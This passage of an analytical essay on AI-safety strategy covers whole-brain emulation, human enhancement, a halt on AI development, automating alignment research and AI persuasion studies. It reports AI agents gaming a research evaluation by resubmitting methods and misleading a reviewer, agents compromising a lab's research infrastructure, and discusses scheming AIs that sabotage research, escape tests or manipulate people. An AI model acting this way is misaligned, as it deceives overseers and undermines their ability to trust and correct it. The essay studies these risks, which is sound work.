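| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain scanned, tracing under way | About 80% of the brain | Eye control, reactions to moving scenes |
| Mouse | 1 mm³ of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons, or 1% | Pieces of cortex with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | About 1 mm³, less than a millionth of the brain | Small patches in patients | Feasibility tests with simplified neurons |

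In the human sample, people have fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

The best evidence of a faithful model comes from the fruit fly. Shiu and colleagues built the model in 2024 from a map of more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million connections. They tuned a single number, the strength of every connection, so that activating the fly's sugar sensors made a neuron that extends its mouthpart fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. Of the 164 predictions they compared with experiments on real flies, 91% were correct.

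That is a striking result from tuning one number, but the predictions mostly concern two well-studied circuits, for feeding and for cleaning the antennae. The model's neurons are silent until stimulated, and it leaves out most chemical signalling. Zanichelli and colleagues also report that Cowley and colleagues trained a different fly model on the courtship behaviour of 459 pairs of flies, switching off one type of neuron at a time. That model learned to predict behaviour, but its activity had only a 35% correlation with recordings from real neurons, which somewhat supports the worry about filling gaps with machine learning.

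Slow progress in emulating the roundworm is a reason for caution about timing. Scientists have had its wiring diagram for almost forty years and still can't emulate it faithfully. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the most advanced simulation of the worm in 2026 can move about but can't learn, and doesn't copy any individual worm.

AI has contributed most to tracing neurons through the images. In a first test on a fly brain in 2018, tracing took 11.2 hours of human work per neuron. A later project used automatic tracing and needed only 19 minutes of human checking per neuron, which still added up to 33 person-years. The cost per neuron has dropped from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Newer tracing software makes far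 fewer errors, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect checking to stop being the main expense. This is all specialised software that helps human scientists, so we can infer little from it about how quickly an AGI could do the whole job.

Max Schons, who led the report, guesses that the first convincing mouse emulation might cost about a billion dollars in the 2030s, and the first human one tens of billions by the late 2040s. These guesses depend on success with a smaller brain first. He adds that the costs could easily be ten times higher and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years.

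### The speed and the wait

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts the limit for the uploads on today's hardware at about five times normal speed, far below 10,000 times. A simulated brain advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and every chip has to finish one step before any can start the next. At five times normal speed, the chips have 20 microseconds per step, and calculation alone takes about 11. At ten times, they have only 10 microseconds, which is too short. At 10,000 times, they would have 10 nanoseconds, in which light travels about three metres, so a signal couldn't cross a large data centre.

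Over a six-month lead, the difference is enormous:

| Speed | Time each researcher gets | Work by all fifty |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 months | 25 researcher-years |
| 5 times | 2.5 years | 125 researcher-years |
| 10,000 times | 5,000 years | 250,000 researcher-years |

The post also estimates that each emulation needs about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly to hold the state of its connections in memory. Fifty emulations would need a million chips and cost about $2 million per hour. Running at five times normal speed, they would do the work of 250 people, whom a developer could hire for much less. Yudkowsky's AGI therefore has to design a new kind of computer as well as a scanner.

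The developer would also have to wait months for an upload, even with an AGI to do the thinking. The post estimates 3 to 12 months to learn the rules of neurons, partly because laboratory neurons take one to three months to mature, then 2 to 4 months to test the method on a mouse and another 2 to 4 to scan a human. It calls six months in total very optimistic and more than a year more likely. If open-weight models trail by four months, as Epoch AI measured in 2026, the developer's lead would end before the first upload was running.

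These estimates assume that the AGI uses improved versions of present methods. The author doubts that even a superintelligence could find a fundamentally better way to scan, since it would have to read petabytes of information out of brain tissue at a resolution of about 15 nanometres. But the author admits not having tried hard to think of one, and Yudkowsky's example relies on molecular machines, which might do the job much faster. At 10,000 times normal speed, each upload would get 192 subjective years from a single remaining week of the lead. The developer then faces a familiar conflict, because the AGI that could finish in time is the one that can invent molecular machines, while a weaker and safer one would probably be too late.

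### Making people smarter

Researchers could also improve their own brains. Arbital lists enhancement as a potential pivotal act if the best enhanced humans are significantly and qualitatively smarter than the smartest people today. An expensive treatment that adds 5 IQ points, and doesn't work reliably on people who are already very smart, doesn't count. The gene therapy that raises everyone to an IQ of 120 is only borderline, presumably because it would produce many more capable people without making the best researchers any better.

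*Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, sets the target for human enhancement at one or two steps beyond Einstein. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is solvable, but that people aren't yet smart enough for their confidence in a solution to be good evidence that it works. Alchemists, for example, were sincerely convinced that they were close to making gold. Somebody slightly smarter than Einstein might notice when they were fooling themselves, and might reach the point where the plans they expect to work do work. People need that ability if they get only one try at aligning a superintelligence.

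A commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy update thought that ordinary humans might solve alignment within ten years. The commenter counted only about 10 to 20 people who have tried original approaches, many of whom share the same assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, and Lorentz and Poincaré had many of the ideas of special relativity but did not take the last step. The commenter concludes that the field needs people who start from different assumptions. The example does not fit well with the claim about ordinary humans, because Einstein, who took the last step, was exceptional.

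Several biological routes might work:

- **Selecting embryos repeatedly.** Scientists would choose the embryos with the best genetic scores, turn their cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these for another round. In theory, this could produce an average IQ in the 300s, according to *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025). No existing test could measure such a score. A proposed variant selects among cells at the division that produces eggs and sperm.
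- **Editing the genes of embryos.** This could introduce many helpful variants directly.
- **Editing the brains of adults.** It would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, but the edits would have to reach a great many cells in a living brain.
- **Connecting brains to computers.** People have so far mostly speculated about how this would improve problem-solving.

Both embryo routes take decades even if the technique works immediately, because a child born today won't be a senior researcher before about 2050. Adult editing could be faster, but it is far from ready. In the discussion of *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, someone who works on gene editing reported slow but significant progress over the previous year, including several new ways to edit more efficiently. They still thought smart people working on alignment now were most likely to solve it, and wanted enhancement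 to be ready in case the world paused AI.

The research is at an early stage. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that much science is relevant to the subject but that few people discuss the technical challenge directly. Its reading list runs from 2014 to 2025 and consists of reviews, proposals and analyses of what might be possible. There is some money for practical work. *SFF's HSEE grant round* describes a Survival and Flourishing Fund grant round for human self-enhancement, for which one adviser was interested in projects on embryo genetics, brain gene editing and brain interfaces.

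None of these routes requires an AGI. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI specialised in biotechnology might speed up the work, and such a system could be passively safe. So enhancement easily passes the test of danger, at least as far as the AI is concerned, but it is too slow. They don't offer it as a way to survive the next breakthrough in AI, which might come within a few years, and they think even enhanced researchers probably couldn't solve alignment quickly enough to win a race.

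Enhancement might also make people less eager to race to build AGI. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) argues that if millions of geniuses were already curing cancer and ageing, people would have less reason to gamble on AGI for the same benefits. That seems plausible for the public, but less so for a company that expects to own the AGI. The effect also depends on the geniuses arriving before AGI does.

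Enhanced people might themselves be dangerous. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* describes them as effectively a successor species. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that they would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else. They concede that a power grab is a reasonable worry, and would choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and put them in a well-designed institution. Much of this disagreement is about how much to enhance people. A person slightly smarter than Einstein would probably still be recognisably human, but nobody has experience with a person whose IQ is 300.

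### From a task for an AGI to a use for a halt

In 2017, MIRI expected an AGI to develop the technology that would end the acute risk period, and Yudkowsky gave uploading as one example. By December 2020, Soares had written that the research MIRI began in 2017 had largely failed. MIRI (2024) then announced that it would put policy and communications ahead of research and seek an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. MIRI had less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and more hope in governments because the public had taken the risk more seriously than MIRI expected. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presented a long halt as the likely use of an "off switch" for AI development.

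The 2024 update gives enhancement and emulation a new role. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that humanity should make people smarter, for instance by uploading them, before attempting alignment. Soares adds that regulators would struggle to tell when it had become safe to resume work on AGI, but that they could judge much more easily whether an emulation or an enhancement had succeeded, and that trying either would be far less risky. Others at MIRI vary in how much hope they have for this approach.

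In the earlier plan, an AGI would upload researchers during a short lead, and their work would keep the world safe from later AGIs. Now governments would first have to remove that danger by halting AI development, and the smarter humans would then work out how to end the halt safely. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* also finds the strongest case for emulation under a worldwide moratorium, but estimates only about a 1% chance that the world agrees to one and emulations are useful.

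A halt would also have to be long. The post's estimate of about a year assumes that an AGI does the scientific work, which a halt that begins before AGI would rule out. The halt would then have to last until the late 2040s or later, by Schons's estimate, or until the first enhanced children grow up.

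## Having AI do the alignment research

AI laboratories want to build AI that is just capable enough to do alignment research, rather than wait until the 2040s for smarter researchers. They would then rely on its results to align stronger systems. In 2022, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, called such an AI a "minimal viable product" for alignment, after the business term for the simplest useful version of a product.

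Leike thought that a complete solution to alignment might be beyond humans, but that they might not have to find it themselves. They would only have to align one AI well enough for it to speed up research on aligning the next. It wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, because machines work faster and can try many things in parallel. It wouldn't need the open internet either, and it could be useful even if people never extracted everything it knew. Leike found it much easier to tell whether an alignment idea is promising than to come up with a good one, so he imagined people picking the best of 100 or a million AI-written ideas.

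The main drawback he saw was that an AI able to do alignment research might speed up AI in general more than alignment. Much of the daily work in alignment resembles ordinary machine-learning research, so an AI that can do one can probably do the other. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* considered getting good alignment research out of early AIs about as important as doing the research directly, but warned that delegation can fail in many ways. The commenter also thought working hard on a task by hand is a great way to prepare for automating it.

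In 2023, OpenAI formed a Superalignment team, led by Leike and co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The team planned to build a trustworthy automated alignment researcher at about human level and have it solve the rest of the problem. They wanted to finish within four years, according to *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the podcast AXRP. Leike later moved to Anthropic, where his team studies how to align an automated alignment researcher.

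In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI now aims more broadly for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that would work under human supervision on both deep learning and alignment. It hopes the system could help solve alignment and build defences against dangerous AI. The same system is therefore supposed to make AI both safer and more powerful, which is the combination Leike had worried about. OpenAI also admits that it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in his own post for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

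### Helping researchers and replacing them

AI can take over some or nearly all of the research. Suppose a team wants to know whether a language model lies. An AI helper would write the code and run the tests that the team had chosen. An AI that replaced a human researcher would also decide which tests could settle the question and interpret the results. The team could go further and let AIs judge whether the answer was good enough to build the next model on.

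In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "alignment MVP" for AI that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. People might still supervise it. He uses "hand-off" for the point when humans no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe and good. Before then, they could read the work as it came out and intervene only when they found a problem, without necessarily approving every step, provided they found the problem in time.

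Carlsmith argues that developers should aim to build an alignment MVP before a superintelligence. An aligned superintelligence would count as an alignment MVP, so an MVP can't be harder to build. And if humans could align a superintelligence alone, they could also do it with the MVP's expert help. Building an MVP first can therefore work whenever humans could succeed alone, and perhaps also when they couldn't.

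The argument is a comparison of difficulty, and it leaves out the consequences of failure. A team that fails without AI has no solution and probably knows it, while a team that relies on badly aligned AI may end up believing in a wrong solution. Carlsmith thinks many objections to automating alignment research come from this risk.

### When faster research would be enough

A helper that speeds up alignment research a little isn't pivotal by Yudkowsky's strict definition, because many other things help alignment research too. The case for calling an alignment MVP pivotal is stronger, because thousands of copies might do decades of work in months, much like the fifty uploads, which Yudkowsky does count as pivotal. But the uploads would all work on alignment and belong to a single project. With an alignment MVP, rivals would probably have their own AI researchers within months, and developers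 would also use AI researchers to make AI more capable.

Suppose alignment needs A researcher-years of work and people complete a of them per year, while building a superintelligence needs C researcher-years and people complete c per year. Alignment comes first only if

A/a < C/c.

Having AI do the research changes the outcome only if it speeds up alignment much more than capabilities. Suppose, using invented figures, that alignment needs 3,000 researcher-years and has 100 researchers, so it takes 30 years, while superintelligence needs 20,000 researcher-years and has 2,000 researchers, so it takes ten. If AI makes both groups 60 times faster, alignment takes six months and superintelligence takes two months. Alignment still comes too late, and people have much less time to notice. But if AI makes alignment research 60 times faster and capabilities research only ten times faster, alignment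 takes six months and superintelligence takes a year.

AI may well speed up alignment research less than capabilities research. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that developers can ultimately measure progress in capabilities by things like revenue, and can recover from a failure and try again, while for alignment they have only fallible human judgement. Lermen, in *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, also expects capabilities to speed up more. But alignment experiments often need much less computing power, as Carlsmith notes, so a lab with limited hardware could run more of them.

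A developer can improve the ratio by holding back its own capabilities research, but the freed resources won't necessarily go to alignment. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its new model Astra because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power it gave to training experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Computing power for experiments with other models grew by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop.

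A correct solution doesn't protect anyone from a developer who ignores it. The first developer could publish its method, and rivals would have good reason to adopt it if it was cheap and left their systems just as capable, since a misaligned superintelligence would kill them too. But if ten developers can each build a superintelligence, and each has an independent 95% chance of applying the method properly, the chance that all ten do is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To improve on that, the first developer would have to get governments to require the method, or take a further act by building a more powerful aligned AI that could protect everyone from the other developers' systems.

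The uploads would face the same problem after solving alignment, and Yudkowsky still counts them as sufficient. By that standard, a working alignment MVP would also be sufficient if it arrived while enough of the lead was left, because it would change the conditions for ending the acute risk period. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith proposes using AI labour to strengthen several "security factors" at once. Besides alignment research, this labour would include assessing risks, restraining the development of capabilities and making the rest of the world harder to attack.

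### What the researcher would have to know

Yudkowsky ranked alignment research as more dangerous than designing molecular machines because the AI would have to understand AI code and human psychology. Carlsmith quotes an interview in which Yudkowsky also lists game theory, computer security, adversarial situations and detailed thinking about how AI could fail. A researcher who wants to catch a deceptive AI has to work out how it would deceive people, and one who designs a secure test has to think about how an AI might escape from it. An AI with the wrong goals could use the same knowledge to deceive people or escape. Because the job requires understanding how minds work, it is unsuitable for a behaviorist genie, which is not allowed to model minds in any detail.

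By comparison, Yudkowsky thinks that an AI looking for ways to make adults smarter would mainly have to understand biology. He expects that people who tried this would probably die too, but it keeps the AI away from more of the dangerous subjects.

Soares has a different worry, that research might change what the researcher wants. Someone working on an open-ended problem has to keep asking what they are trying to achieve. Suppose an AI is assigned to make its successor honest, and the successor's score on an honesty test goes up for what looks like a shallow reason. A good researcher would ask what the test was for and whether the higher score mattered. Soares fears that an AI in the habit of asking such questions will also ask them about its own goals, and may decide that it wants something other than what its makers intended. Yudkowsky similarly doubts that anyone could train an AI to imitate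 him successfully without it becoming dangerous.

Carlsmith agrees that alignment research involves more dangerous subjects than most science, and that this counts in favour of narrower jobs. But today's leading AIs have already read about all these subjects, because they learn from text on the internet. Developers would have to train an AI very differently to keep it ignorant of them. AIs would also help more slowly in most of the narrower jobs, so relying on those jobs would require a longer pause in AI development. He thinks the additional risk of having AI do alignment research is worth taking.

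He also questions whether an alignment researcher needs the kind of mind that Soares describes. The field has a long-term goal, but each AI could work on a limited task with a near-term target, as in the myopic training that Farquhar and colleagues tested. An AI that studies the inside of a neural network may not need to know much about its own situation. This reply works well for an AI that runs experiments, but it is less convincing for one that chooses research directions as well as the best humans do, because choosing directions requires asking what the work is for.

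The worst case is scheming, in which an AI secretly works toward goals of its own. A schemer could sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas. Carlsmith sees three ways to get safe research anyway:

- The first capable researchers might not be schemers. He thought it quite unlikely in 2025 that the models of the day were scheming, and if alignment MVPs come soon, developers will probably build them in similar ways.
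- Developers might detect scheming and train AIs that don't do it, possibly with the help of weaker AI.
- They might get useful work out of schemers by checking everything very thoroughly and blocking every way to do harm. Carlsmith finds this frightening and would use it only until the research showed how to avoid scheming.

Recent events make it hard to describe the laboratories' research systems as passively safe. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training and brought it back with much stricter limits. A few weeks later, preliminary evidence emerged that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Neither event shows that these systems have lasting goals of their own, but a laboratory that uses its best model for alignment research now has to contain that model.

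A critic of Yudkowsky and Soares's book guessed that things would go fine if the early AIs were well aligned, wise and reasonably good at forming beliefs, because they would develop much better alignment techniques themselves. Someone replied that this assumes the alignment problem has already been solved. Carlsmith doesn't think the plan is circular. People can build an AI that does physics without first making great progress in physics, and he is cautiously optimistic that they can build an alignment researcher with roughly the kind of experiments they already do. The comparison holds for ability but doesn't help much with trust, because a physics AI isn't supposed to tell people whether its successor is safe.

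### Judging the results

People also disagree about whether humans could tell good alignment research from bad. Leike claims in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that judging academic research, including alignment research, is easier than producing it. Yudkowsky answers that people have watched him and Christiano argue for ten years and still can't tell who is right, even though both are honest humans and an AI might not be honest. A commenter on *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* recalls a simulated hand that learned to look as if it were holding a ball, and imagines an AI similarly learning to write alignment plans that only look right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, argues that even AIs that aren't scheming could produce compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments.

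Some kinds of research are harder to judge than others. Carlsmith distinguishes work that raises a number, such as a score on a test for deception, from normal science, where people evaluate experiments and explanations. People have a good record of judging both. They are much worse at judging what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or an overall case that a superintelligence would be safe, where they can only think and argue. Yudkowsky himself makes an exception for interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, because people can see whether its results are good.

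Carlsmith therefore wants to automate the experimental work first and use the results to find out how far people can trust AI with the rest of the research. For example, developers could train an AI on problems of difficulty 1 and test it on problems of difficulty 2, where they still know the answers. If it does honest work there, that is some evidence that it will also do honest work on problems of difficulty 3, where they don't know the answers. A scheming AI would invalidate this test by behaving well until nobody could check its work.

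### Raising a score

The best results so far come from research in which AI agents try to improve a measured score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study published in August, covers ten failures, including lying under pressure, agreeing with users' false beliefs and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a small open-weight model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, received a score and tried again. It could see the other agents' results but couldn't copy answers from a stronger model. The evaluator rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

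The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A model that goes from 60% to 70% closes 10/40 of the gap, or 25%. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores for a failure with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark doesn't improve. A method that closes 40%, 40% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks scores zero, although the ordinary average is 27%. This stopped the agents from scoring well by improving on one test and ignoring the others.

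Scores rose for all ten failures. The top method for each failure also beat the untreated model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. The improvements were partial. In comparison runs on users' false beliefs, for example, the agents closed about 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's abilities intact. But the humans had at most eight hours and couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.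 They suggest that humans build the tests and refine the methods, and let AI search through the possibilities. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human.

The agents mostly relied on what humans had already published. In their work on users' false beliefs, 98% of their methods built on the same approach from the literature, and in a single run without the literature review, they scored nearly nine percentage points lower. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, they resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and in eight they tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Chen and colleagues caught the cheating by reading the agents' reasoning, and they warn that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

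One experiment came closer to the laboratories' plan of having a weaker AI align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. It needed only about 2,400 training examples. If later solutions need as little data, rivals will have little reason to reject them as too expensive.

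But the stronger model was only slightly stronger, scoring 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index against 156 for Sonnet 5. The 65% also comes from the audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to do well on. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvement survives long further training on other tasks. They also point out that agents can't fix a failure that nobody has a test for, and that some failures may appear only when an AI works for days, so each attempt would take far longer than half an hour. Both problems would apply to a superintelligence that behaves well until it can take over, since nobody could safely test it by giving it the chance.

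### Answering an open question

AI did much worse when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question, which is close to alignment research, asks how language models' personas are structured and how people can control them. The other asks how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. The agent worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for its own thinking and additional money for GPUs. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

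They rejected both papers, scoring the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the human authors' own. But they dropped good ideas after small, weak tests. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that none would, which Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, called "a huge leap".

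That mistake would be dangerous in alignment research. An AI could look for six signs of deception in its successor, find none, and report that the successor is honest. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this kind of error. The AI wouldn't have to be scheming to make it, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in their agents, which gave up attractive claims when the data went against them.

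The agents could also ask other AIs to review their drafts. These reviewers noticed many of the problems that the human authors later raised, and the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to start again. Better use of these reviews might help, but since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would recognise a good one.

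Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and nearly all the same failures appeared. They plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5, which may do better. The agents in this study and in most of Chen and colleagues' experiments used Claude Opus 4.8. The model found methods that beat experienced researchers' untested ideas when it had a score to raise, but it gave up on promising ideas within hours when it had none. This fits Carlsmith's view that experiments with clear feedback are easier to automate, but it also suggests that going from automating such experiments to an alignment MVP is a large step.

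### The research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organization was getting 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices.

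These figures measure how much the agents work, and OpenAI doesn't claim that research has become 3.1 times faster. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI gives no separate figures for alignment, so it's unclear how much of the agents' work makes stronger systems safer.

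OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. Those tasks limit how much AI can speed up research. If humans must still do a share h of a project and AI does the rest instantly, the project goes at most 1/h times as fast. If choosing the question and judging the answer make up a fifth of the work, the limit is five times. The 60-fold increase in the earlier example would require humans to do no more than one-sixtieth of the work, unless they let the AIs continue and checked the results afterwards. A developer who needs decades of alignment research before a four-month lead runs out would therefore have to hand over nearly all of the judgement to AI, and judgement is the part that Kirgis and colleagues' agents did worst.

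## Persuasion, shared defences and an agreed halt

Destroying chips, uploading researchers and automating alignment research all depend on one developer's AGI achieving something before rivals catch up. An AI could also try to change the minds of those rivals, or of the voters and governments that regulate them. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* describes a mild version of this, in which someone releases GPT-4 on Twitter to improve public reasoning with scientifically literate arguments about everything. He thought this would be cool but too weak, because it wouldn't stop Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later.

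### A language model on Twitter

Yudkowsky wrote this in June 2022, nine months before OpenAI released GPT-4. Something close to his example has existed since March 2025, when X (formerly Twitter) began letting anyone tag the chatbot Grok under a post and ask whether the post is true. Grok replies in public, usually within seconds.

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a competing bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports that the gap nearly disappeared in a later version of the study, which used 188 posts (57.9% against 59.3%). Renault, Mosleh and Rand also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans,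 in which AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok.

*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges from Grok's first three months on X. Grok's replies typically reached only small audiences, and 76.8% of the users called on it just once. Fewer than a fifth of the requests asked it to verify anything.

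Grok does fill a gap that human correction leaves. X's main correction system is Community Notes, in which volunteers write notes and X displays those that people with differing views rate as helpful. Wack and Warren looked at 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to check in early 2026, and only 3.3% of them carried a displayed note. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts to be true, whereas X never displays a note confirming that a post is accurate. However, only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, so users often had to trust an answer without one.

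AI can also write the notes. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings by Community Notes volunteers. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all preferred the AI's notes on average. The advantage was about ten percentage points among centrists and shrank toward both extremes. Even so, X displayed 13% of the AI's notes and 18% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this largely to timing, because X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, and late notes collect fewer ratings.

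So Yudkowsky's example has turned out roughly as he said. The AI is fairly accurate and somewhat useful. None of these studies tested for an effect on AI developers, and it is hard to see how better-checked posts would stop a careless developer. A better-informed public might vote for stricter rules, but many other things inform the public too, which is the pool-of-goodness problem again.

### Out-persuading the experts

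A developer could use a language model more boldly than for checking facts on request, by having it argue for a particular policy, such as a ban on building AGI. There is now good evidence of how well that works. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run for the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, with 18,978 conversations in all. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Discussions in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

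| Persuader | Shift compared with neutral chat (points) |
|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament among laypeople | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

The human debaters chose the issues, got about eight hours of paid research time and competed for a top prize of £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did reliably better than the AI.

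The AI won mainly by volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People were bad at detecting false claims, whose share of a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with the feeling that the other side had made things up.

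In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The effects on giving were gone after four and a half months. A campaign that talked to people in the last week before a referendum could get most of the 13 points, but a ban on AGI might have to last for decades, through many elections.

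Reaching enough people is also a problem. An AI company could manage the roughly 23 million hours needed to hold a 14-minute conversation with each of 100 million people, which no canvassing firm could do. But the people in these experiments had signed up and were being paid. Hackenburg and colleagues note that such long conversations are hard to reproduce elsewhere, and that for mass persuasion the number of people reached can matter more than how persuasive each message is.

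The other side would also have an AI. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) shows that a model can talk people into false beliefs, although a correction after the conversation reversed the effect. Developers have some control over whether their models do this. When the experimenters had GPT 5.2 argue for a conspiracy theory, belief in it dropped by 14 points. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the companies supplying the best models could decide which positions those models will argue for. This is awkward for anyone who wants to use AI to campaign for a halt, because those same companies would have to stop.

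### Would a sufficient persuader be safe?

A persuader might need to win over only the few hundred people who run the governments and laboratories that matter, rather than the public. An AI that could reliably talk all of them into stopping would end the acute risk period, at least until they were replaced. They would be hard to persuade because they have advisers and strong interests, and they already know the subject. In the experiments, the AI's advantage over humans was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Moving average opinion by 13 points is also much easier than changing the mind of every person on a list.

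An AI that could do it would have the kind of ability that developers should avoid under the minimality principle. Yudkowsky's list of systems that have to be aligned on the first critical try, as it appears on MIRI's website, includes one that is smart enough to treat humans as manipulable machinery and has any two-way channel to them. The AI would necessarily have such a channel to its human operators. If it can convince a hostile head of state to give up a weapons programme, it can probably convince an engineer that a worrying test result is harmless.

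One defender of pivotal acts has imagined a benign version, in which a fully aligned AI persuades the world to back away from catastrophe through superhumanly good arguments, without deception or anything like mind control. This assumes that someone has already solved alignment, so the first AGI can't use this approach to gain time for solving it.

Current AI persuaders are much less alarming. The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when it had to write at their pace, so it seems to be doing roughly what a good debater does, only more of it. A developer could also restrict it to claims with sources that people can check. Such a system might be passively safe. It would presumably help if the case for a halt is sound, but humans would still have to win the argument politically.

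### Many institutions instead of one

In June 2022, about two weeks after *AGI Ruin* appeared, AI researcher Andrew Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* proposed pursuing the goal of a pivotal act without relying on a single actor. Critch agreed with Yudkowsky that no weak pivotal act exists, and took this as a reason for nobody to try to change the world's course alone. A pivotal outcome is a state of the world that makes humanity much safer. It could come about through a pivotal process, to which many companies and states contribute.

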